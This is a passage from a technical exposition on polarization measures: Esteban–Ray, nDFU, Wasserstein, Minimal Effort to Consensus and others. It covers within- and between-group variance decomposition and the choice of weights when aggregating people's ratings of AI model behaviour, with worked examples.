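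Ordinary distance and squared distance are both convex. Any convex alienation function works with any exponent above 0 and up to about 1.6, the same range Esteban and Ray found. With squared distance, the exponent can go up to about 1.9.

If people are treated as divisible, groups can be arbitrarily small, and squared distance then violates Axiom 1. For example, with one large group at 0 and two equal small groups at 0.9 and 1, merging the small groups at 0.95 lowers their average squared distance from the large group from 0.905 to 0.9025. It also makes their members identify more strongly, since each now belongs to a group twice the size. At an exponent of 1, the loss outweighs the gain only if each small group has fewer than one member for every 360 people in the large group. That cannot happen here with a panel of 100, because each small group has at least one member.

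The original index can rank distributions in an order that few people would expect. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol start with three equal clusters, one in the middle and one at each end. They then move half of the middle cluster very close to one end and half very close to the other. The Esteban–Ray index rates the new distribution as less polarized at every exponent from 0.3 up, although most people would call it more polarized because only two clear camps remain.

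A version with 90 people shows why. Before the move, 30 people are at each of 0, 0.5 and 1. Afterwards, 30 are at 0, 15 at 0.1, 15 at 0.9 and 30 at 1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute distance | 0.444 | 0.489 |
| Esteban–Ray index, exponent 1 | 0.148 | 0.137 |
| The same with squared distance | 0.111 | 0.126 |

<br>

The 30 people in the middle formed one group before the move. They now form two groups of 15, because the index puts people in the same group only if they gave exactly the same answer. At an exponent of 1, this halves their identification, and the increase in their average distance from other people is too small to make up for it. With these numbers, the reversal begins at an exponent of about 0.49. Squaring the distances gives more weight to the gap between the two ends and restores the expected order.

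In Crespo and Raventós-Pujol's own example, squared distance gives the expected ranking at every permitted exponent. In their second example, which has more groups, the original index fails above an exponent of about 0.5, while squared distance works up to 1.45. They conclude that researchers should choose how alienation grows with distance to suit what they are studying, and that some published findings of no effect from polarization should be re-examined.

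Squared distance still does not remove the underlying problem. If the people at 0.1 and 0.9 move the last 0.1 to 0 and 1, the two camps of 45 score 0.25 under either version, roughly double the score before the move. A change that hardly anyone would notice on a rating scale should not have such a large effect.

Alienation may also level off at large distances. Someone who considers a response unacceptable may feel no more opposed to a person who rates it 5 than to one who rates it 4. A function that levels off is not convex, so it violates Axiom 2. Suppose alienation stops growing at a distance of 0.5. In the picture for Axiom 2, the 20 people in between are already more than 0.5 from the larger group, so moving further away adds no alienation from that group, but it reduces alienation from the smaller group by bringing them closer to it. The index falls from 0.107 to 0.101 instead of rising.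 At an exponent of 1, Condition H and the other two axioms still hold, so a researcher who believes that alienation levels off can drop Axiom 2 and keep the rest.

Other measures make the same choice explicit. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (2026) defines a measure based on the effort needed to change people's opinions, with separate exponents for group size and distance.

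### Scales with many points

The rule that only identical answers form a group causes the most trouble on fine scales, such as Li and colleagues' 0-to-100 scale. Suppose 50 people are spread evenly over the ratings 0 to 4 and another 50 over 96 to 100. Almost anyone would see two camps, but the formula counts ten groups of ten. At an exponent of 1, the index is only 0.049, lower than the 0.08 for case B, whose answers cover the whole scale evenly.

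One solution is to combine nearby ratings into wider bands before calculating the index, but then the result depends on where the bands begin and end. Duclos and colleagues instead replaced the share of people at each point with a density, a smooth curve whose height shows how closely people are packed around each point:

$$P_\gamma = \int\!\!\int f(x)^{1+\gamma} f(y)\,|y-x|\,dy\,dx$$

Here *f* is the density of opinions, or of incomes in their work. How strongly a person identifies with others depends on the height of *f* at that person's position, so small differences within a camp no longer split it into separate groups.

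They derived this formula from new axioms, in which groups are humps on a curve rather than single points. If there is only one hump, squeezing it towards its centre must not raise polarization. If there are three equally spaced humps of the same shape and the outer two are the same size, squeezing the outer two must not lower it. Squeezing a hump reduces the distances between people inside it but increases their identification. The condition on one hump keeps the exponent from exceeding 1, and the condition on three keeps it from falling below 0.25.

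At an exponent of 1, the upper end of that range, the index does not change when all opinions move the same proportion of the way towards the mean. Musco and colleagues built this property into their definition, but Duclos and colleagues do not think a good measure must have it, and it suits ratings of a model's behaviour poorly. An exponent below 1 avoids it.

To estimate the curve from a sample, they use a kernel estimator, which spreads each person's answer over a small range and adds up the results. The analyst must choose the width of this range. For 100 people and an exponent of 1, their rule of thumb, which they checked against the normal distribution, gives a width of 0.47 standard deviations. In the example with two camps near 0 and 100, that is about 23 points, which would make the curve much flatter than the camps really are and extend it beyond the ends of the scale. The rule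 suits the thousands of households in their income data better than it suits a panel of 100 raters.

For a five-point scale, the original index is a better choice than the continuous version because the points are far enough apart to treat as separate answers. When every response falls on one of five points, the height of the continuous version's curve depends almost entirely on how much smoothing the analyst applies.

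Duclos and colleagues also show how to break the index into parts:

$$P_\gamma = \bar{a}\,\bar{\iota}\,(1+\rho)$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is average alienation, which equals the mean absolute distance, and $\bar{\iota}$ is average identification. The term ρ is positive if people who identify most with their group also tend to be furthest from everyone else. Reporting all three shows whether a high score comes from large distances or from closely packed groups.

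One study applied the index to household incomes in 21 countries, after dividing each country's incomes by their mean. In data from around 1990, the Czech Republic had the lowest inequality but only the 11th lowest polarization at an exponent of 1. The United States and the United Kingdom had almost the same inequality, yet at that exponent the United States had the 9th lowest polarization and the United Kingdom the 19th. At an exponent of 0.25, the two countries ranked next to each other in polarization. The axioms allow a range of exponents, so an analyst should check whether a ranking holds across that range.

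The comparison also shows that a high score on the index does not prove a split into opposing camps. British incomes scored higher because more people were bunched around one clear peak, while American incomes were spread more evenly. Neither country had two separate camps. Duclos and colleagues acknowledge that a skewed distribution with one peak can score higher than some distributions with two. Analysts therefore need to look at the shape of the answers as well. The next section, "Measuring two camps on a rating scale", covers measures designed to detect opposing camps and expert ratings used to test how well the Esteban–Ray index matches people's judgement.

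## Measuring two camps on a rating scale

Some measures of a histogram's shape detect a second peak. Others compare the answers with an even split between the two ends of the scale, as in case A, or with complete agreement.

### The bimodality coefficient

The bimodality coefficient is a distribution's squared skewness (how lopsided it is) plus 1, all divided by its kurtosis. Kurtosis here is 3 for the normal bell curve, while in the version DiMaggio and colleagues used it is 0. *Quantifying Polarization* (Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual benchmark as about 0.55, the value for an even spread over a continuous scale. Higher values count as a sign of two or more peaks.

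If everyone gives one of two answers, the coefficient is 1 in a large sample, regardless of how far apart the answers are or how many people give each. Cases A and C both score 1, and so does a population in which 99% choose a rating of 1 and 1% choose a rating of 2.

The coefficient can also suggest two peaks when there is only one. Suppose 60 people choose 1, 20 choose 2, 10 choose 3, 6 choose 4 and 4 choose 5. The histogram falls steadily from a single peak, but its skewness raises the coefficient to 0.75. Di Martino and colleagues found the same problem in 10,000 simulated opinions with this shape. They advise caution because lopsided distributions are common in debates where one side is much larger, such as those over vaccines.

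Hartigan's dip test checks whether an apparent second peak could be due to chance. It finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the answers and measures the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. It then checks how often random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution produce a gap that large. The test suits continuous scales. On a five-point scale, answers pile up on five values, which can register as separate peaks. In case B the histogram is flat, but the gap is about 0.1, roughly twice the threshold for rejecting a single peak with 100 people.

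### Van der Eijk, and Tastle and Wierman

Cees van der Eijk's coefficient of agreement divides the histogram into horizontal layers, so that all the answers in a layer are equally common. A layer scores 1 if it contains only one answer, 0 if it covers the whole scale, and −1 if it contains only the two ends. Empty points between the answers lower the score, and empty points outside them raise it. The coefficient is the average of the layers' scores, weighted by the number of people in each layer. Ruedin (2023), in *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt*, describes software that reverses the coefficient and rescales it into a polarization score from 0 to 1.

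In case C, the bottom layer has 20 people at each end and scores −1. The other 60 people all chose a rating of 1, so their layer scores 1. The average, weighted by the number of people in each layer, is 0.2, which converts to a polarization score of 0.4. Case B scores 0.5, so an even spread counts as more polarized than an 80–20 split between opposite ends.

Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima (2021), in *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments*, state that an even split between any two non-neighbouring points has a polarization score of 1. The formula in Di Martino and colleagues' paper gives 1 only when the camps are at the two ends of the scale. It gives 0.42 for an even split between 3 and 5, again less than for an even spread. In Di Martino and colleagues' simulations, the score likewise missed two visible peaks that were close together and detected them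 only when they were further apart.

Tastle and Wierman's measure, dissention, is the average of −log₂(1 − *u*) over everyone, where *u* is the distance of a person's rating from the mean, divided by the length of the scale. The logarithm gives extra weight to ratings far from the mean. Cases A, B and C score 1, 0.57 and 0.72.

Despite the logarithm, dissention behaves much like the variance. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* uses Kendall's tau to compare how several measures rank every possible set of answers from 100 people on a five-point scale, about 2.3 million distributions if mirror images count once. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of distributions that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau between dissention and the variance is 0.92. Dissention therefore adds little for someone who already reports the variance,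 and it does not distinguish opposing camps from answers that are simply spread out.

### nDFU

The normalized distance from unimodality, or nDFU, starts from the tallest bar of the histogram. If there is only one peak, no bar is taller than the previous one as one moves away from it. nDFU is the largest rise that breaks this rule, divided by the height of the tallest bar:

$$\text{nDFU} = \frac{1}{f_m}\,\max_{i \neq m} \begin{cases} f_i - f_{i-1} & \text{if } i > m \\ f_i - f_{i+1} & \text{if } i < m \end{cases}$$

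Here $f_i$ is the share of people who give answer *i*, and *m* is the position of the tallest bar. If there is no rise anywhere, the score is 0.

In case A, the bars at the two ends are equally tall, so either can serve as the tallest. The other rises by 0.5 from an empty point, so nDFU is 0.5/0.5 = 1. Case B has no rise and scores 0. In case C, the bar at 5 rises by 0.2 and the tallest bar is 0.8, so nDFU is 0.25. Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024), in *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language*, added the division by the tallest bar to make the measure easier to interpret and to use in machine learning. Without the division, the highest possible score is 0.5, which case A reaches.

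nDFU avoids the false alarms of the bimodality coefficient, since a lopsided histogram with a single peak scores 0. However, it does not depend on how far apart the peaks are. If 50 people say 3 and 50 say 5, the score is 1, the same as in case A. On the question of whether a model should comply, half of these people are undecided and the rest favour complying, whereas the two halves of case A want opposite things. If the 50 people at 5 move to 4, the score drops from 1 to 0, because the two bars are now neighbours and form one peak. The measure also does not count the peaks, so three equal camps at 1, 3 and 5 score 1 as well.

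The score depends on the largest single step up, not on the size of the second camp. Suppose 40 people choose 1, nobody chooses 2, and 10, 20 and 30 people choose 3, 4 and 5. The second camp has 60 people, but its bars rise by only 10 at a time, so nDFU is 10/40 = 0.25, the same as in case C, where the second camp has 20 people.

nDFU is more misleading on fine scales. A broad hump that rises gradually over many points scores low. But if people on a 0-to-100 scale round to the nearest ten, with ten people at each of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, nDFU is 1 even though the answers are evenly spread. As with the Esteban–Ray index, analysts therefore need to group fine ratings into a few wider bands first (Di Martino and colleagues used eight). Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos used nDFU in their study of annotator groups, described under "Annotators who judge AI output".

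### Spread, clustering and the Wasserstein index

Lee and Sobel (2024), in *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index*, began with axioms, as Esteban and Ray did, but for polarization into two camps only. Three of their five axioms are technical. The index must depend only on the distribution of answers, it must be based on a proper mathematical distance, and that distance must grow in proportion when the scale is stretched. The other two concern people on the same side of a centre, usually the median:

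- **Spread.** Polarization must not fall when people move further from the centre.
- **Clustering.** Polarization must not fall when people on one side move closer together and their average stays the same.

Three panels of 100 people show how common measures behave. Clustering increases from the first panel to the second, because the people at 1 and 3 move to 2. Spread increases from the second to the third, because half of the people at 2 move out to 1. Under the axioms, no score should fall at either step.

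| | 25 at 1, 25 at 3, 50 at 5 | 50 at 2, 50 at 5 | 25 at 1, 25 at 2, 50 at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Tastle–Wierman dissention | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Bimodality coefficient | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Van der Eijk, as polarization | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| nDFU | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Esteban–Ray index, exponent 1 | 0.156 | 0.188 | 0.172 |
| Wasserstein index, power 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
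| Wasserstein index, power 2 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Lee and Sobel show that the variance fails the clustering axiom, and dissention fails it here too. They also reject the bimodality coefficient because it does not reflect two camps moving apart and because its small-sample version depends on the number of people. In the table it even falls when people move outwards, as do nDFU, Van der Eijk's score and the Esteban–Ray index.

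Lee and Sobel's own index measures how close the answers are to an even split between the two ends. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least movement that turns one into the other. To reach an even split as cheaply as possible, the lower half of the panel moves to the bottom of the scale and the upper half moves to the top. With answers between 0 and 1, the index is

$$I_r = 1 - 2^{1/r}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} |x_k - t_k|^r\right)^{1/r}$$

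Here $x_k$ is the *k*th lowest answer, and $t_k$ is 0 for the lower half of the answers and 1 for the upper half. The power $r \ge 1$ sets how heavily long moves count.

At a power of 1, case A scores 1 because nobody has to move. In case B, the people at the ends stay there, those at 0.25 and 0.75 move by 0.25, and those in the middle split between the two ends, moving by 0.5. The average move is 0.2, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. In case C, 30 of the 80 people at the bottom must cross the whole scale, so the average move is 0.3 and the index is 0.4. At a power of 2, cases B and C score 0.61 and 0.23.

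At a power of 1, the index satisfies the clustering axiom only because the axiom allows a tie. Bringing people on one side closer together never changes the score, as the first two panels show, so this version cannot distinguish a tight camp from a loose one. A power of 2 makes the score rise with clustering, but it also gives an index of 0.29 when all 100 people choose the midpoint, which is higher than for the 80–20 split in case C. Lee and Sobel consider it an advantage that agreement at an end of the scale scores lower than agreement in the middle, since extreme opinions are harder to change. That may suit a study of how opinion could develop, but it is a serious drawback for a developer, because a panel in full agreement at the midpoint would look more polarized than one with a clear minority.

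Lee and Sobel also allow centres other than the median, such as a neutral point on the scale. Everyone below the neutral point then moves to the bottom and everyone above it to the top, so the comparison is no longer with an even split. Case C would then score 1, but so would a panel in which everybody gave a rating of 1, a problem that using the median avoids.

### Minimal Effort to Consensus

Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) measures how far people are from agreement. It is the smallest total effort needed to bring everyone to the same point *y*:

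$$\text{MEC}_{a,b} = \min_{0 \le y \le 1}\; \sum_i p_i^{\,a}\,|x_i - y|^{\,b}$$

As before, $p_i$ is the share of people who give answer $x_i$. The exponent *a* sets how strongly group size counts and corresponds to 1 plus the identification exponent in the Esteban–Ray index. The exponent *b* sets how quickly effort grows with distance.

With both exponents at 1, the median is the meeting point that requires the least total movement. Case A then scores 0.5, because half the panel has to cross the whole scale. Case B scores 0.3, the average distance people move to meet in the middle. Case C scores 0.2, because the 20 people at the top move to join the other 80.

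These scores are exactly half the Wasserstein index at a power of 1. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* explains this by proving that the effort needed to reach agreement and the effort needed to reach an even split between the ends always add up to the same total, so moving closer to one means moving equally far from the other. In this version, both measures are the average distance from the median, which is a measure of dispersion. If *b* is 2 instead, MEC is the variance.

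MEC takes account of how united the camps are only if *a* is above 1, in which case it satisfies all three of Esteban and Ray's axioms. It also rises when part of a middle group moves slightly towards each end, a change that can wrongly lower the Esteban–Ray index. With half the population in the middle and a quarter at each end, moving 10% of the population outwards by 0.1 on each side lowers the Esteban–Ray index at an exponent of 0.8. MEC rises because the middle is the meeting point, so moving people away from it adds effort.

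However, MEC can fall when part of an outer group becomes more extreme. Suppose 40 people give a rating of 2, 60 give a rating of 4, and both exponents are 2. If a few of the 60 move to 5, MEC falls, and it exceeds its original value only after more than 17 have moved. The new group is too small to have much weight, and the group it left is now smaller. This conflicts with Lee and Sobel's spread axiom, under which no move away from the centre may lower polarization. The choice of measure depends on whether polarization should reflect the strength of organized blocs or how far individuals are from the centre. For judgements about a model, where a few people may have noticed a serious harm, it seems wrong for the score to fall when their objection becomes stronger.

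MEC, like the Esteban–Ray index, counts only identical answers as one group. When *a* is 2, MEC roughly halves if each camp in case A splits evenly between two neighbouring ratings on a fine scale.

The calculation also gives the point of agreement that takes the least total effort. When two groups differ in size, the smaller one always bears more of the effort. In case C with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, everybody meets at 0.2, and the 20 people in the minority bear 80% of the effort. This split results from minimizing the total and doesn't imply that the minority should give way. The meeting point also isn't necessarily a good compromise. In case A it is the midpoint whenever *b* is above 1, although nobody on the panel chose it.

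### Comparison with expert ratings

Since the axioms conflict, Koudenburg and colleagues asked researchers how polarized they considered various distributions. They invited 294 researchers who had recently published on polarization and related topics, and 60 took part, including 47 political scientists. Each expert saw 15 histograms of 100 answers on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and rated each one from 0 to 100. The instructions defined polarization as the degree of dividedness and gave two examples with a score of 0 (everybody at one end, or everybody in the middle) and one with a score of 100 (the same distribution as case A). Koudenburg and colleagues excluded two experts who had probably misunderstood the scale and averaged the ratings of the other 58.

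Koudenburg and colleagues then built an index to fit these averages. It counts pairs of people on opposite sides of the neutral point and weights them by distance: 1.07 for two points apart, 1.35 for three and 1.98 for four. It gives no weight to pairs on the same side or pairs that include someone at the neutral point. When the researchers estimated the weights for these pairs from the ratings, without allowing negative values, the best-fitting weights were zero.

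Two of their histograms show how polarization differs from dispersion. In the first, 40, 11, 28, 19 and 2 people give the answers 1 to 5. In the second, the numbers are 7, 38, 8, 37 and 10, with a clear camp on each side of neutral. The first has a slightly higher standard deviation, at 1.23 against 1.19, but its score on the new index is 29, against 51 for the second.

Koudenburg and colleagues compared the measures by their root mean squared error against the experts' average rating. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* uses the same ratings but compares rankings by Kendall's tau.

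| Measure | Typical error, in points | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Koudenburg and colleagues' index | 7.6 | – |
| Van der Eijk, as polarization | 11.4 | 0.67 |
| Esteban–Ray index, exponent 0.8 | 14.8 | 0.89 |
| Esteban–Ray index, exponent 1.6 | 25.9 | 0.52 |
| Standard deviation, rescaled | 27.9 | – |
| MEC, both exponents 1 | – | 0.77 |
| MEC, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.15 | – | 0.89 |

Van der Eijk's score has a smaller error than the Esteban–Ray index at 0.8 but ranks the histograms less well. Part of the Esteban–Ray index's error comes from its units, because Koudenburg and colleagues did not rescale it to run from 0 to 100. Rankings do not depend on units, so tau is the better basis for comparison. A tau of 0.89 means a measure and the experts disagree on the order of about 6 of the 105 pairs of histograms.

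The 0.89 for MEC, however, is the best it can do on these 15 histograms, because the exponents 2 and 1.15 came from an exhaustive search on the same histograms. The paper leaves a theoretical justification for the two values to future work. The matching Esteban–Ray figure also comes from that index's best setting. Koudenburg and colleagues tested their own index on histograms left out of the fitting, one at a time, and its typical error rose from 7.6 to 9.6. Without a similar check for MEC, the 0.77 with both exponents at 1 is a safer guide to how well the basic idea matches expert judgement.

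Fifteen histograms also leave much undecided. The next table gives scores on four measures for the three example cases and for the panel with 50 people at 3 and 50 at 5. Each score is shown as a share of case A's score.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C | 50 at 3, 50 at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esteban–Ray index, exponent 0.8 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| MEC, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.15 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
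| Koudenburg and colleagues' index | 1 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0 |
| nDFU | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The Esteban–Ray index and MEC match the experts equally well at these settings but rank cases B and C in opposite orders, so agreement with the experts does not show whether an even spread is more polarized than an 80–20 split.

The experts' written explanations show that they did not all have the same concept in mind. Of the 44 whose answers Koudenburg and colleagues could classify, 77% mentioned clusters, 43% extreme positions, 39% distance and only 16% balance between the sides. One wrote that the distance between groups was merely a matter of scale, which is close to the idea behind nDFU. The average rating combines these views. It is good evidence of how specialists, mostly political scientists, read a histogram after seeing the same three examples, but not evidence that a high score predicts conflict.

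The results apply less well to AI output rated on a scale without a neutral point. On a scale from "should refuse" to "should comply", people at the midpoint may object to neither, so it can make sense to leave them out of a measure of opposition. A helpfulness rating from 1 to 5, as in HelpSteer2, has no neutral point, because a 3 means moderately helpful. If half the annotators rated a response 3 and half rated it 5, Koudenburg and colleagues' index would be 0 even though the annotators disagreed about the response's quality.

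## Disagreement within and between groups, and how groups are weighted

Case A has the same histogram whether its two camps match given groups, such as age bands, or cut across them. Analysts can tell the two situations apart by splitting the variance into within-group and between-group parts.

The distance from the overall mean to a person's answer has two parts: the distance from the overall mean to the group's mean, and the distance from the group's mean to the answer. Squaring their sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Within any group, the distances from the group's mean average to zero, so the products cancel. Averaging over everyone leaves

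$$\sigma^2 = \sum_g w_g\,\sigma_g^2 + \sum_g w_g\,(\mu_g-\mu)^2$$

Here $w_g$ is the group weight, $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g^2$ are the mean and variance of group *g*, and $\mu$ is the overall mean under the same weights. The first sum is the variance within groups, and the second is the variance between them. The between-group share is the second sum divided by $\sigma^2$.

| Case A, with 50 people in each age group | Under 40 who say 5 | 40 and over who say 5 | Total variance | Variance between groups | Between-group share |
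|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split follows age | 50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Split partly follows age | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 36% |
| Split runs through each age group | 25 | 25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |

All three rows have the same histogram, so every measure in the previous sections gives them the same score. In the top row, a developer could satisfy everyone by giving each age group its own default. In the bottom row, separate defaults would be no better than a single one. In the middle row, even a 36% share means that separate defaults would satisfy 80 of the 100 people, compared with 50 for a single default.

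Population geneticists use the same split, as *A Tsallis-Entropy Lens on Genetic Variation* (2025) explains. They measure diversity by 2*p*(1 − *p*), the chance that two randomly drawn copies of a gene differ. Their fixation index is the fraction of total diversity that comes from differences between subpopulations. It approaches 1 only if the subpopulations carry different variants and have almost no diversity within them.

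The between-group share therefore depends on how much people disagree within groups as well as on the gap between them. If two equally weighted groups have approval rates of 40% and 60%, the between-group share is 4%. If the rates are 0% and 20%, the gap is still 20 percentage points, but the share is 11%. Geneticists sometimes add an absolute measure of differentiation for this reason, and reports of a between-group share for preference data should likewise include the gap.

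### Comparing pairs of people

The split also has a pairwise form. Let $D_{gg}$ be the mean squared distance between two people drawn from group *g*, and $D_{gh}$ the same for one person from group *g* and one from group *h*. On a yes/no question, these are simply the chances that the two people differ. Then

$$D_{gh} - \frac{D_{gg}+D_{hh}}{2} = (\mu_g-\mu_h)^2$$

If people from different groups disagree no more than people from the same group, the group averages are equal. In the middle row of the table, two people from the same age group disagree 32% of the time, and two people from different age groups disagree 68% of the time. The difference, 0.36, is the square of the gap between the group averages, 0.60. The variance between groups is the sum, over all pairs of groups, of the squared gap times the product of the two groups' weights.

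In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) apply the pairwise idea to annotators. Their group association index divides the agreement among a group's members by the agreement between members and everyone else. A value above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders, and a value of 1 means they agree equally with both. They mostly measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and a version of it for raters from separate groups. To check whether a result could be due to chance, they shuffle the raters' demographic profiles many times and recalculate.

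Because the index is a ratio, it can be high even when agreement is low both within a group and with others. The two agreement figures are therefore more informative than their ratio. In a dataset of social media comments rated for offensiveness, raters over 50 from China and culturally related countries had an index of 2.2, but their agreement was only 0.137 among themselves and 0.061 with others. White men in a dataset of chatbot conversations had a lower index, 1.26, although they agreed more both among themselves (0.218) and with others (0.173).

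Variance has another limitation on rating scales, because its between-group part depends only on group averages. Suppose everyone in one group rates a response 3, while half of another group rates it 1 and half rates it 5. Both groups average 3, so the between-group share of variance is 0%, even though their ratings are distributed very differently. Mean absolute distance does detect this difference. With distances scaled from 0 to 1, two people from different groups are 0.5 apart on average. Two people from the same group are 0 apart in the first group and 0.5 apart on average in the second, which gives an overall average of 0.25. This problem doesn't occur with yes/no questions, where the average fully describes a group's answers.

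### How weights change the share

Suppose 20% of a majority group and 80% of a minority group approve of some behaviour by a model, and the majority makes up 90% of the population.

With population weights, overall approval is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%, so the total variance is 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924. The variance between groups is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.0324, or about 17% of the total.

With equal weights, overall approval is 50% and the total variance is 0.25. The variance between groups is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.09, which is 36% of the total.

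Both calculations use the same answers, so two people from the same group still differ 32% of the time and two from different groups 68% of the time. The weights change only how often a pair includes one person from each group, which is 18% of the time with population weights and 50% with equal weights. Group weights are separate from the identification exponent, which sets how strongly people identify with those who share their answer.

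Population weights can hide large differences between small groups. *Cohen's f or Mean Standardized Differences?* (2026) discusses this for medical and social experiments, where researchers check whether treatment groups were similar at the start. In its example, three groups contain 87%, 8% and 5% of people. A gap between the largest and smallest groups has a weight of 0.87 × 0.05 = 0.0435. The same gap between the two small groups has a weight of 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, so it adds less than a tenth as much to the variance between groups.

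### What a small share means

Economists have argued for decades about how to interpret a low between-group share of inequality. Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues (2005), in *Re-Interpreting Sub-Group Inequality Decompositions*, recount that Anand found that differences between ethnic groups accounted for only 15% of income inequality in Malaysia in the 1970s, and advised the government to concentrate on inequality within groups. Ravi Kanbur objected that the gap between groups can matter even when its share is small, because social stability can break down once average differences pass some threshold.

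The objection applies to preference data too. In the 90/10 example, most of the majority reject a behaviour that most of the minority approve, yet group membership explains only 17% of the total variance. That share is correct, but it could be misread as showing that membership hardly matters, because it does not measure how serious the conflict between the groups is.

Elbers and colleagues also point out that a share of 100% is rarely possible, because it would require everyone within each group to have the same income, or each household to be its own group. They therefore compare the inequality between groups with the maximum possible given the groups' sizes and the population's income distribution. The conventional share for racial or ethnic groups is almost the same in Brazil (16%) and Panama (17%), but inequality between these groups is 20% of the possible maximum in Brazil and 36% in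 Panama.

In the 90/10 example, 26 of 100 people approve. The groups would differ most if all ten minority members approved, leaving 16 approvers among the 90 in the majority. The variance between groups would then be about 0.061, so the actual 0.0324 is 53% of the maximum. With equal weights, the maximum equals the total variance of 0.25, so the figure stays at 36%. Equal weights therefore give the larger conventional share but the smaller fraction of the maximum.

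The benchmark also shows why the between-group share suits groups defined in advance better than groups found from the answers. If an analyst sorts the people in case B by their answers and splits them into a lower and an upper half, the halves average 0.2 and 0.8 and the between-group share is 72%. This is the highest share two equal groups can have in case B, and it comes entirely from the sorting, because the answers are evenly spread.

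### Population shares, equal weights or stakes

Weighting each group by its population share counts every person equally. This suits measuring how much two people drawn at random from the population disagree, and how much of that disagreement is associated with group membership. Harper, King and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities*, argue for it using two American counties. If every county had equal weight, each of the roughly 20,000 residents of Lamoille County in Vermont would count 500 times as much as each of the 10 million in Los Angeles County. Population weights also change with demographics, so a minority whose share of the population triples gets three times the weight.

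The proportions of groups in a dataset may differ from those in the population of interest. If a developer recruits 50 annotators from each of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of its users, the unadjusted figures give the groups equal weight. To describe its users, the developer has to reweight the answers to match those shares. *Cohen's f or Mean Standardized Differences?* makes the same point about experiments, where sample proportions alone do not establish the right weights.

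Recruitment affects published results. Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed two datasets, both designed to have similar numbers of raters in chosen demographic groups. One had roughly equal numbers from each of eight world regions, so when the index compares North Americans with everyone else, the comparison group is drawn about equally from the other seven regions. A pool recruited in proportion to world population could give a different result.

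Giving each group equal weight is suited instead to measuring how far apart the groups are, regardless of their size. Harper and colleagues also present a case for this approach. If someone has already decided that equality between racial groups matters, it is unclear why a disadvantage should matter less because the group is small. They compare the choice of weights to the United States Congress, where the Senate weights states equally and the House of Representatives weights individuals equally. A developer might use equal group weights to learn whether one default would be acceptable in each of several countries, including small ones.

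The choice of weights can reverse a trend. Harper and colleagues measured inequality in life expectancy between American counties from 1969–1973 to 1999–2003. Inequality rose by 21.2% on a measure that weights counties equally and fell by 10.4% on one that weights them by population. Weighting may not explain the whole reversal, because the measures also use different reference points (the county with the highest life expectancy in one, the population average in the other). *A reference-invariant health disparity index based on Rényi divergence* (2013) isolates the effect of weighting by calculating one index with both sets of weights. The results agree when the groups are men and women, whose numbers are almost equal, so the choice of weights matters only for groups of unequal size.

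Weighting by stakes gives more weight to people whom a decision affects more. It suits measurements of how much the people affected disagree, which can matter for a behaviour that most users never encounter. For example, how a model responds to people who describe an eating disorder affects those people far more than other users.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it, and that equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as in most general elections. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people with little at stake override those with a great deal, which they consider disrespectful to the people most affected. They also prove that if everyone votes in their own interest, and each vote is weighted by the difference the decision makes to that person, majority voting selects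 the option with the greater total benefit. For example, if a change would make 90 people each lose 1 unit of benefit and 10 people each gain 12, it fails under equal votes but passes under weighted votes, because the total gain of 120 exceeds the total loss of 90. The theorem also covers weights that count benefits to worse-off people more heavily.

In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) support weighting by stakes but reject that extra weight for the worse off. They ground their view in personal autonomy. In their example, three people vote on three proposals, each of which greatly affects a different person. Each person supports the proposal that affects them most and opposes the other two. All three proposals fail two to one if votes are equal, but pass if votes are weighted by stakes, so everybody gets their way on the decision that matters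 most to them.

Angell and Huseby also disagree with Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, who would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. With preference data, this would be like giving each user 100 points to spread over all the behaviours under review. Under Angell and Huseby's view, a user strongly affected by many behaviours would have more total influence than a user affected by few. One objection is that rich people would gain power because they have more property and investments at stake. Angell and Huseby reply that poor people have important interests too, and that the sum of money at stake does not determine how strong an interest is. They accept that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

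Stakes are hard to measure in practice. Angell and Huseby's weights require knowing how many of a person's interests a decision affects, how important those interests are and how strongly it affects them. Preference datasets rarely include this information. Brighouse and Fleurbaey stress that feeling strongly about an issue is not enough, so asking people how much they care would not establish their stakes, and people who knew the purpose of the question could exaggerate. Both arguments are also about who should decide, so they support weighting by stakes when a developer uses the data to choose a default, but not when a researcher only wants to describe public opinion.

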